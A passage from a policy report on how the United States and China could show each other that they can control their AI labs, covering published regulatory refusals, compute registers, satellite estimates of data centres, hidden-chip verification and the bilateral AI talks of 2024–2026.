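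For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept its letters refusing to approve drugs confidential and left companies to announce the news. A 2015 study by FDA researchers in the medical journal BMJ compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned only 14 per cent of the problems that the FDA had raised, and in 11 cases the company issued no release. A rival that relied on AI labs to report when they had been refused approval could expect similar gaps. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past letters, with trade secrets removed, and in September it said it would release new ones promptly.

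A company that expects a refusal from the European Medicines Agency, or from an AI regulator, could withdraw its application first, which would keep the refusal rate low. The agency therefore publishes withdrawals as well as refusals. It also publishes a monthly list of the medicines it is evaluating, so readers can follow an application from that list to its outcome.

These regulators publish their decisions mainly for patients, investors and local residents. Such audiences would also make a record of AI approvals more credible, because a lab's investors or competitors could object if a published refusal were false. American officials give these audiences even less to check than the CAC does, because the US government has kept its framework for testing AI models secret.

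### What publication would cost

AI labs have more to lose from disclosure than most applicants. The Interim Measures let officials ask about the sources and types of a model's training data, and require those officials to keep commercial secrets confidential. A detailed refusal could reveal to competitors how a lab built its model. It could also help criminals if it described questions that got past the model's safeguards or the kinds of attack the model could carry out.

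Publishing refusals would also embarrass both the lab and the government. Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree, and its investors would want to know if the CAC had rejected its latest model. The lab's embarrassment would make a refusal more believable, because a listed company would be unlikely to help stage one. Beijing would find it awkward to give its reasons, because many refusals probably concern political content and a full explanation would draw attention to what the government censors.

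An AI regulator could avoid much of this cost by publishing its decisions with the sensitive parts removed. The American nuclear regulator requires applicants that want to keep part of a document secret to submit a second version for the public, with a sworn statement explaining what they removed.

| What the regulator publishes | What a rival could learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Total applications, refusals and withdrawals | How often the regulator turns companies away | Very little |
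| The lab, the product and the date | Whether the product stayed off the market | Embarrassment and possible losses for investors |
| A broad reason, such as paperwork, political content or dangerous abilities | Whether the case resembles anything an agreement would cover | Some embarrassment for the government |
| The changes the lab made before approval | What the lab gave up | Some risk to trade secrets |
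| The test questions and the model's answers | How demanding the test was | Help for competitors and criminals |

The first three rows would give a rival most of the useful evidence, and none of them reveals how a model works. Officials could reduce the risk further by waiting six months before naming a dangerous model, but a rival could not use the evidence until then. They could also have an outside body confirm that the redacted version matched the original, because a government that chooses what to remove could use redactions to hide a weak case instead of a trade secret.

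A regulator that had to publish every refusal might also start telling labs privately not to apply, so the record would show neither an application nor a refusal. Requiring labs to register a planned model before training begins would make this harder, because officials would have to account for every registered model that never reached the market. China's filing rules don't require this.

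## Would a public register of AI computing power show control?

A compute register is an official list of large AI computing sites, with their owners and capacity. A government could start with these sites if it wants to know about an AI model before training begins. Companies would rather keep much of this information private, so a government that made them disclose it would show some control over them. A rival could check parts of the register on its own by photographing the sites from space.

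### Why governments can count computing power

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm in seconds, but chips are expensive physical objects, and a lab needs thousands of them to train a frontier model. They also come from few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. A government with access to those companies could count chips as they leave the factory. Once installed, the chips give off so much heat that a large site needs cooling equipment big enough to see from above.

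The research group Epoch AI keeps a public directory of data centres that shows what a register entry could contain. Its entry for a site in Inner Mongolia, *Huawei Horinger*, lists the owner and chip types, and puts the site's power at 170 megawatts (MW) and its cost at $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the site has as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of comparison.

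An official register could also list who uses each data center and what large training runs they carry out there. Outsiders often cannot find this out, because labs rent capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon and sometimes keep the arrangement secret, as Epoch acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

A register could track individual chips instead of buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because secret data centres may be hard to find and a lab may be able to spread one training run across several sites.

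### American reporting rules

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government about any plan to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. They also had to report the existence and location of any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, so about 100,000 of them would have reached the cluster threshold. At 40 per cent of its top speed, such a cluster would have needed 29 days to complete 10^26 operations.

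Even so, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that companies never had to run particular tests or report particular abilities. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn the order into a regular reporting duty for AI developers and cloud computing providers (Shepardson, *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

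The reports went to the government, not the public. A foreign official could read the order but could not tell how many companies had obeyed it or whether their figures were right. The requirement also lasted less than 15 months, so a rival would have had little reason to rely on it in a long agreement.

By late 2026 members of Congress had introduced several bills on data centres, mostly because voters worried about electricity and water. One would require yearly environmental reports from AI sites above 50 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports without confidential business information. A 2024 version of the bill made reporting voluntary.

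The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* would cover sites of 25 MW or more, but the public would see only regional totals. An operator that negligently failed to report to the federal government would pay $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. For a company hiding a site as expensive as Horinger, a year's payments would equal about 0.1 per cent of the construction cost.

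Neither bill covers chips or training runs, though a public figure for a site's power use would help a rival estimate how many chips the site could hold. Other bills would require developers to disclose information before they build an AI data centre (FastDemocracy, *HR 8488*, 2026) or have the Commerce Department survey the resources that data centres consume (AIP, *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026*, 2026). King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a bill that would create a public register of frontier models, but not of the computers behind them. All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

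### What China records and what it publishes

Chinese officials probably already hold much of the information a register would need. Under rules from 2023, they review the energy use of construction projects that will consume at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. A data centre that draws about 0.6 MW continuously would reach that level, so the government should have a file on every large site. But those files are reliable only if local officials are honest, and in the Fuzhou bitcoin case local officials falsified the electricity statistics.

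Beijing publishes far less than it collects. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that officials at a government-backed conference in 2025 announced a national total of 788 exaFLOPS as of June that year. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, so the total equals nearly 800,000 H100s if the officials counted operations as Nvidia does. A foreign analyst cannot check a national total against photographs or find out whose chips it includes. According to *New report details China’s push to dominate artificial intelligence* (Erwin, 2025), the company Strider Technologies and an American research group did their own count and found more than 250 sites that China had built or announced. That count cannot confirm the official total either, because it includes sites that have only been announced and have no chips.

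Washington may not have a good estimate of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible one, and calls for cloud companies to identify their customers so that officials can learn how Chinese firms use American computing power.

### Reporting and completeness

A rival could conclude from a register that companies report to their government when it tells them to. The rival would need much more evidence to conclude that nobody has a hidden site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates checking what a country has declared from making sure that it has left nothing out.

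Washington could test the first claim with a sample. Suppose Beijing publishes a register, and American analysts pick 50 large Chinese data centres at random from satellite images and find all 50 listed. If the register omitted 10 per cent of such sites, the chance of this result would be only 0.5 per cent, so widespread evasion is very unlikely. But if it omitted 1 per cent, the chance would be 60 per cent. The sample would also include only sites that the analysts could recognise, and a lab that wanted to hide a data centre would try to disguise it.

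An accurate register should still raise Washington's estimate of Beijing's control. Suppose one has a 50 per cent chance of appearing if Beijing can make companies report and a 10 per cent chance if it cannot. Washington's estimate that Beijing can make them report would then rise from an initial 40 per cent to 77 per cent. But making companies report is easier than making them stop. If the chance of an accurate register were 50 per cent when Beijing could halt a training run and 30 per cent when it could not, Washington's estimate that Beijing could halt one would rise only from 40 to 53 per cent. A register that stays accurate would be better evidence than a single edition, because the government has to keep bearing what Quek calls an installment cost.

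### What outsiders measured at Horinger

Outsiders can already produce a rough register entry without the owner's help. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how Epoch did this for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The researchers bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. From the size and type of the other units, they calculated that the four remaining buildings could shed enough heat for the computers inside to use 286 MW of power.

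They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the tower fans had coloured "ghosts", which suggested they were turning. Three buildings appeared to be in use. The researchers worked out which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips took four months to go from sale to operation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

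Together these chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Huawei reported to a register that the site held the equivalent of 50,000 or 130,000 H100s, Epoch could not contradict it.

National estimates can be more precise than estimates for single sites, because errors at different sites partly cancel. If each of 25 equal sites had an independent error of 60 per cent, the error in their total would be about 12 per cent. But if analysts misjudged the efficiency of Huawei's chips, they would make the same mistake at every site that uses them, and adding up more of these sites would not reduce the percentage error.

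Sales figures are another check on the total. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and that Horinger had about 11 per cent of them. That share is plausible, but the check is not fully independent, because the researchers had already used the sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings.

### A register of one million chips

Suppose Beijing's register declares computing capacity equal to one million H100s. American analysts estimate from chip sales, power use and satellite images that China has between 0.9 and 1.3 million. The declared figure falls within that range, so the register may be complete, may omit the equivalent of up to 300,000 H100s, or may overstate the total because companies listed chips they had not yet installed.

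If the range is a 90 per cent range around 1.1 million and errors follow a bell curve, Washington can calculate more exactly how much the estimate should change its suspicions. The table shows this for an official who initially sees an 80 per cent chance that the register is complete and a 20 per cent chance that Beijing or its companies have hidden a particular number of chips.

| Number of chips the official suspects are hidden | Suspicion before the estimate | Suspicion after it |
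|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 26% |
| 200,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 300,000 | 20% | 8% |
| 500,000 | 20% | 0.2% |

The official can practically rule out 500,000 hidden chips, but should be slightly more worried than before about 100,000, because the middle of the range is 1.1 million. A hidden stock of 100,000 would matter because it is the size of cluster that American companies had to report under the 2023 order, and it could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations in a month.

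Better estimates would narrow the gap but not close it. Even if analysts could put China's total at between 0.98 and 1.05 million chips, 50,000 could still be missing, and those chips could finish the same run in about two months.

If Washington found an undeclared site, it would still have to work out whether the company had deceived Beijing or Beijing had left the site out on purpose. An official energy review and a grid connection would suggest that at least local officials knew about it.

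### The difficulty of proving that nothing is missing

Researchers know who owns most AI chips but not where most of them are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch was looking only for the largest sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

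Small sites are much harder to find than large ones. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its satellite images and missed all four below that size. This is only one test, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a country might be able to conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult.

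A country hiding AI chips from a register would be more likely to use a disguised or underground site on land than the seabed, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* They considered whether a country could train a model on 100,000 H100s underwater. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a model on 16,384 H100s, and technicians cannot easily reach a chip inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. A satellite would probably miss the heat from a working site, but the builders would need a shipyard that could make pressure vessels and one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable cable-laying ships, which foreign governments could track.

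The strictest proposals would require governments to find very small sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s' worth of chips outside a monitored facility. That equipment costs about $500,000 and is less than a six-hundredth of the smallest amount satellites can reliably detect. The proposal therefore relies on other methods, including sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

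Tracking new chips from the factory would make the search easier over time. If every new chip went straight into a monitored site, governments would need to look only for chips that existed when the agreement began, and those would soon make up a small share of the total. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts worldwide growth at about 3.3 times a year. If China's capacity grew at that rate, 100,000 hidden chips that made up 10 per cent of it would make up 3 per cent a year later. But those chips could still do the same amount of training, and better algorithms would let a lab do more with them.

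Inspectors could start with simple methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Later, inspectors might verify a chip's location by having it exchange signals with servers in known places, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This would work only if nobody could extract the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies. Baker and colleagues list devices that could monitor what chips are doing, but expect that these could be evaded until researchers have done much more work on them. Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers are closer to ready, though their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are.

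A register of large training runs would need another kind of check, which researchers call compute accounting. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors confirm how 6.9 million of those were used, 300,000 remain unexplained. A training run of 10^24 operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow, takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40 per cent of top speed, so it could not fit into that remainder. Three such sites would have 900,000 unexplained chip-hours in total, which would be enough if the lab could link the sites. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the accounts of all a lab's sites.

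### Objections to a register

Data centres could become targets in a war, and a public list of addresses would help an attacker. Patell and Guest's warning about preventive attacks is a reason to take this risk seriously. But a capable rival can already find the biggest sites, and Epoch publishes estimates for many of them. A government could reduce the remaining risk by listing small sites only by region, although outsiders could then check fewer entries.

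Companies object that a register would reveal their plans, since competitors could estimate the size of a lab's next model from its chip purchases. Officials could publish each site's total capacity after a delay of a few months and give the details only to inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests trial inspections that cover only the largest clusters and protect trade secrets.

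Relying on confidential inspections would make a register less useful as a signal before an agreement, because a rival needs to estimate a government's control before it signs and treaty inspectors normally arrive afterwards. Before signing, the two countries could hold a trial in which each chose a few of the other's sites to inspect. Even that might be hard to arrange. Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods for checking an AI agreement, and neither side needs the other's permission to take them.

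Rented capacity abroad would leave a larger gap in a Chinese register than most hidden sites could. Chinese companies can use foreign cloud services equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026, and that could rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). If those figures are right, a register that listed a million chips in China might cover only about half of what Chinese companies could use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* suggests that cloud providers do not share such figures with the public or the US government.

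Beijing could fill this gap by making its labs report the computing power they rent as well as what they own. Washington could then compare those reports with the records of American cloud companies, which it can demand or could obtain by law. This would be an unusually good test of control, because labs would not know which of their contracts Washington could see. If a lab had rented 50,000 chips and told Beijing about 20,000, Washington would know that either the lab had misled Beijing or Beijing had altered the figure before publishing it.

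A Chinese company that owned smuggled chips would be reluctant to list them in the register, since American officials could use the serial numbers to trace the smugglers. The Chinese government might not want the company to list them either. The two governments could agree on a period in which companies could declare any chip without explaining where it came from. The US government would have to give up some prosecutions, but it would learn where the chips were.

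## Why have so few deliberate signals been sent, and what could change that?

As far as the public record shows, neither Washington nor Beijing has presented any of its enforcement actions to the other as proof that it can make its AI labs obey. The actions that reveal most about control had other purposes. The Pentagon wanted wider military use of Claude, and the Commerce Department wanted to keep foreigners away from a model with a security flaw. Beijing undid the sale of Manus, most analysts think, to stop AI technology from leaving the country. China's list of approved AI services mainly helps companies and users at home.

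Some actions did concern the rival, but they were directed against it. On 16 November 2026, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such rules also bind American chip makers, so they are some evidence of Washington's power over its companies, but a Chinese official is more likely to notice China's lost access to chips.

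Either government may have offered evidence privately in the year's closed-door talks on AI. Beijing has sent signals of this kind in other fields. It arrested hackers in 2015 after American officials asked for a sign that it was serious, and in 2019 it let an American official help present the verdict in a fentanyl case. Beijing gave up little by taking either step, so the lack of similar signals on AI needs explaining.

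### Cost, courts and secrecy

In Shenzhen, Trump gave one reason when he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that two months earlier he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after the Shenzhen meeting that this lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing seems to feel the same pressure, since the export rules it proposed in October were much milder than some ideas its officials had discussed in July.

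Neither government has halted a lab's work to impress the other because both fear falling behind. But that fear doesn't explain why they make so little use of the restrictions they have already imposed. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 18 days under an order from Washington, and explaining that order to Beijing would have slowed nobody down. The fear also doesn't always stop a government from restricting its own AI industry. Beijing told large firms to stop ordering an Nvidia chip that they wanted, and it restricts foreign travel by top AI researchers.

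American courts are another possible obstacle. One judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and no court has decided whether export law covers the June order. Congress has passed no law that would give the government clearer authority. If officials staged a demonstration of control and a lab then defeated them in court, Beijing would learn more from the defeat than from the demonstration. But legal limits are probably not the main obstacle, because Chinese courts are very unlikely to stop Beijing, and there is no sign that it sends many more signals than Washington.

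Both governments also keep their best evidence to themselves. China's internet regulator publishes its approvals of AI services but not its refusals. On 30 October the US administration refused to give its framework for testing AI models to an American non-profit group. Yet on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange may not cover what the framework contains, because officials can discuss methods without disclosing pass marks or results. Still, a government willing to discuss its tests with a rival could probably also tell that rival when a model had failed one.

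### The advantage of looking weak

A government might prefer to leave its rival in doubt about whether it controls its AI firms, because, as Putnam noted, a negotiator who is constrained at home can get better terms. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Raising his offer would now leave him worse off than walking away, so a seller who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house has to accept. Schelling noticed that American officials have a similar advantage when Congress has fixed their position by law. They could likewise tell Beijing that the labs and the courts would tolerate only a narrow agreement.

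A government might win better terms by persuading its rival that its labs would reject strict ones, but the rival may then doubt that the labs would obey even mild terms. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 units to the two sides together. If the rival signs, the government gets 5 units when the rival believes it controls its labs and 7 when it pleads weakness. If showing control leads the rival to sign 80 per cent of the time and pleading weakness 50 per cent, the government can expect 4 units from showing control and 3.5 from pleading weakness. Pleading weakness would be the better choice only if the rival signed more than 57 per cent of the time.

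No public statement by either government shows that this calculation has kept it quiet, although a government relying on it would be unlikely to say so. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That assurance would lapse when either man left office, but it was a claim of strength and does not suggest that Trump wants to seem unable to deliver. Beijing would gain even less by claiming to be weak, because many American officials already assume that Chinese labs follow government orders.

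### When control looks like a threat

Evidence that a government controls its AI labs can frighten a rival as well as reassure it. A government that can make a lab stop work could also make it work for the army or the intelligence services. The same action may therefore make the rival more confident that the government has control but more suspicious of how it intends to use it.

Suppose the United States and China are considering an agreement to hold back dangerous models. Beijing thinks it 90 per cent likely that Washington intends to comply and 40 per cent likely that it can make its labs comply, so it puts the overall chance of compliance at 36 per cent. Washington then forces a lab to withdraw a model, and Beijing raises its estimate that Washington can make its labs comply to 77 per cent. If the episode also persuades Beijing that Washington wants the labs' models as weapons, and Beijing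 lowers its estimate that Washington intends to comply to 47 per cent, it still puts the overall chance of compliance at 36 per cent.

According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the harder China and the United States each seek security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become unless they adopt shared guardrails. She also warns against using AI security to justify treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters. A government could do this if it tightened control of its labs to reassure a rival.

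How threatening control looks to a rival depends on how a government uses it. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic accept wider military use of its models, which is what a Chinese official would fear most. The order of 12 June sounds more reassuring because it took models away from users, but it applied to foreigners and left American agencies free to keep using them. A Chinese official would have more reason to feel reassured if the American military had to give up a dangerous model along with everybody else, because Washington would lose something it could have used against China. An order from a civilian regulator, under a published safety rule, would also look less like preparation for war than one from a defence ministry.

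The worry about seeming threatening is an unconvincing explanation for the lack of signals, though. A government with that worry would have hidden its most alarming actions first, but the US government quarrelled with Anthropic in public and tightened its chip restrictions days before a summit.

Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If Beijing believed this promise, it might find American control over the labs less alarming. But the promise does not restrict which models the military can take from a lab, and neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports no joint pledge on military decisions, only Xi's appeal to both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep the technology under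 human control.

### A rival that has not asked

The best-supported explanation is that neither government seems to have asked the other for proof. Their understandings about AI so far require almost nothing of private companies. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the promise that Bessent described in November 2026 also concerns the armed forces. Each president could carry out both by giving orders to his own military, so neither government needed to know whether the other could stop an unwilling lab.

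In each of the earlier disputes over hackers, fentanyl and missile exports, Washington asked for something specific, such as action against particular suspects or a published set of rules, and Beijing took at least a first step. American officials also complain about Chinese AI labs, as they did about Moonshot, but they have demanded better behaviour rather than proof that Beijing could restrain a company.

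A signal is also worth little when negotiations are unlikely. Suppose a demonstration of control costs $100 million and would raise the negotiations' chance of success by 20 percentage points, and that success would be worth $20 billion to the government. If there is only a 2 per cent chance that the two countries will negotiate, the expected benefit of the demonstration is $80 million, which is less than its cost. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected benefit is $400 million. Each government may therefore be waiting for a sign that the other wants to negotiate limits on its labs, and this waiting makes negotiations less likely.

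### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the talks drifted towards politics and trade because the delegations were mismatched. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. The understanding on nuclear weapons followed later that year. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its policy depend on the other's, and that diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

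The two governments then had no formal talks on AI risks for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model. Project Glasswing, which gave chosen partners access to the model, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. In mid-May, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

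The talks began about 18 weeks later, on 20 September, when Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to discuss trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Holding the dialogue under the trade consultations gives it senior leaders and a regular place to meet, but it also ties AI to trade. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, either government could suspend the AI talks too, as China suspended counternarcotics cooperation in 2022.

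Xi's state visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. The two governments did announce a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House promised the next round "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

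By mid-November, neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation there may have replaced a separate meeting. That conversation lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran. Neither Bessent's remarks afterwards nor the Chinese report of the summit mentioned another round of AI talks or a working incident channel. China's Commerce Ministry did announce on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier. Beijing's willingness to publicise a minor trade meeting suggests that the AI round either was postponed or produced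 nothing that officials wanted to announce. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the talks should be for

American experts disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to lead to safety agreements that would restrain China's AI development and impose "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He would keep export controls out of the talks and tighten them separately. His approach depends most on control over the labs, because each government would have to stop its own companies from doing something profitable. It would deal directly with dangerous development, but China would be negotiating limits on its labs while Washington cut off their chips, and it might well see both as one effort to hold it back.

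Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes that the two governments manage crises by agreeing on "red lines" for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biological threats, the theft of models and their use by third parties. This requires less control over AI firms than McGuire's plan, but still a lot. If a Chinese company stole an American model, Beijing could respect the red line only by punishing the company or making it delete the copy. Triolo also wants to involve cyber, AI and intelligence specialists and people with experience of the labs, which would help officials distinguish an accident from an attack.

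Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace favours parallel steps. Each government would test models and restrain development because it thought this wise, and would tell the other what it was doing, without making its steps conditional on the other's. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. The withdrawals were quick and involved no treaty, but the leaders had arranged no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything Gorbachev promised.

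Parallel steps work fairly well for showing that governments control their AI firms, because observers have less reason to suspect that a government is acting for show when it acts for its own reasons. But either government could stop without breaking an agreement.

MacCarthy and Schonander want less than any of this for now. They propose that technical experts regularly compare testing methods and safeguards for a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures in critical infrastructure. The experts would not discuss export controls, Chinese access to American models, or pressure on China to abandon open-source AI. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose aiming for a binding treaty or even shared norms, though they accept that the talks might include red lines and release restrictions after the two sides gradually build confidence.

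Their caution is reasonable after the failure in Geneva, and a modest exchange is the easiest of the four plans to start. It could also show that a government has competent testers, if its officials can explain how they found a flaw in a model. But a government can have competent testers without ever having stopped a lab that wanted to carry on. If confidence in control has to come before an agreement on limits, technical talks alone will probably not create that confidence.

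Chinese scholars who wrote about the dialogue in May mostly preferred narrow cooperation too, although they do not speak for their government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on testing, agreed terms for risks, communication about incidents, and joint or parallel emergency exercises. Her colleague Sun Chenghao was more ambitious. He considered mutually acceptable red lines essential, and wanted to extend the understanding on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and add detailed procedures for assessing risks.

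Cai set the firmest condition, which was reciprocity. She supported exchanges about incidents, methods of evaluating models, and attempts to break models' safeguards. But she said China would not accept being "folded passively" into a review or compliance system that the United States alone had defined. So an American demand that Beijing prove its control over Chinese labs would probably fail unless Washington offered to do the same for its own. Washington might find that offer awkward to make because its powers over labs are so unsettled.

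### Steps that match the obstacles

None of these plans calls for either government to prove that it controls its labs, but several include ideas that officials could adapt for that purpose. The table separates what people have proposed from this report's inferences.

| Step | Obstacle it could reduce | Published proposal | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reciprocal disclosures | Fear of losing ground; one-sided demands | Cai's reciprocity; MacCarthy and Schonander's gradual building of confidence | Exchanging past cases of enforcement |
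| Exercises in which a lab must stop a training run | Lack of any occasion to show control | Xiao's joint or parallel exercises | A compulsory stop |
| Summaries of audits | Secrecy | Exchanges of testing methods, which Cai and Bessent both support | Sharing results |
| Notice of enforcement | Silence about existing actions; fear of hostile motives | The incident channel agreed in September | Using it to report action against a lab |
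| Early warning of a lab's disobedience | The temptation to hide behind weakness | The incident channel agreed in September | Using it to admit a failure of control |

The two governments could most easily start by disclosing past cases, because this would not delay any lab's work. Washington could explain what officials found during the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6, and Beijing could describe one occasion on which it refused to approve a leading lab's product. If they exchanged these accounts on the same day, neither would have to go first. They could begin with cases that revealed little and move to more sensitive ones if the first exchange went well. A government that received a useless account could stop there, having given away very little information.

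The two cases could differ in form, but each would have to include the lab's objections. An American case might consist mainly of letters and court papers, while a Chinese one might be an official order and a record of what the company did next.

The two governments could hold an exercise to produce evidence of control without waiting for a dispute. They could announce a month in which each would order one of its labs to stop a large training run for 24 hours, without telling the lab the date in advance. If a run used 100,000 H100 chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the idle time would cost $4.8 million. Labs regularly save the state of a training run, so the lab could resume almost where it left off.

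A rival would learn more from a successful exercise if it picked the lab itself. If a government picked a friendly lab and paid its costs, the exercise might succeed 90 per cent of the time with real control and 60 per cent of the time without it. A rival that had put the chance of real control at 40 per cent would then raise its estimate to only 50 per cent after a success. If the rival picked the lab, the success rates might be 80 and 25 per cent, and a success would raise its estimate to 68 per cent. A government that doubted its control over its labs would probably refuse such an exercise, and the rival would learn something from the refusal too.

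Even the better version has limits, because a lab might accept a one-day pause that it would fight if it were permanent. The exercise would therefore mainly test whether officials could reach the right people and confirm that the run had stopped. Satellites might show the cooling equipment slowing down, but not if the lab kept its chips busy with other work, so observers would need records from the site. Washington would also need either a new law or the lab's consent, and consent would weaken the evidence of government control.

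Audit summaries could show more about a government's everyday supervision. Six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and Chinese companies can already use outside firms for their security assessments. A summary could include when the auditors examined a model, which dangerous abilities they looked for, and whether the lab changed or delayed anything as a result.

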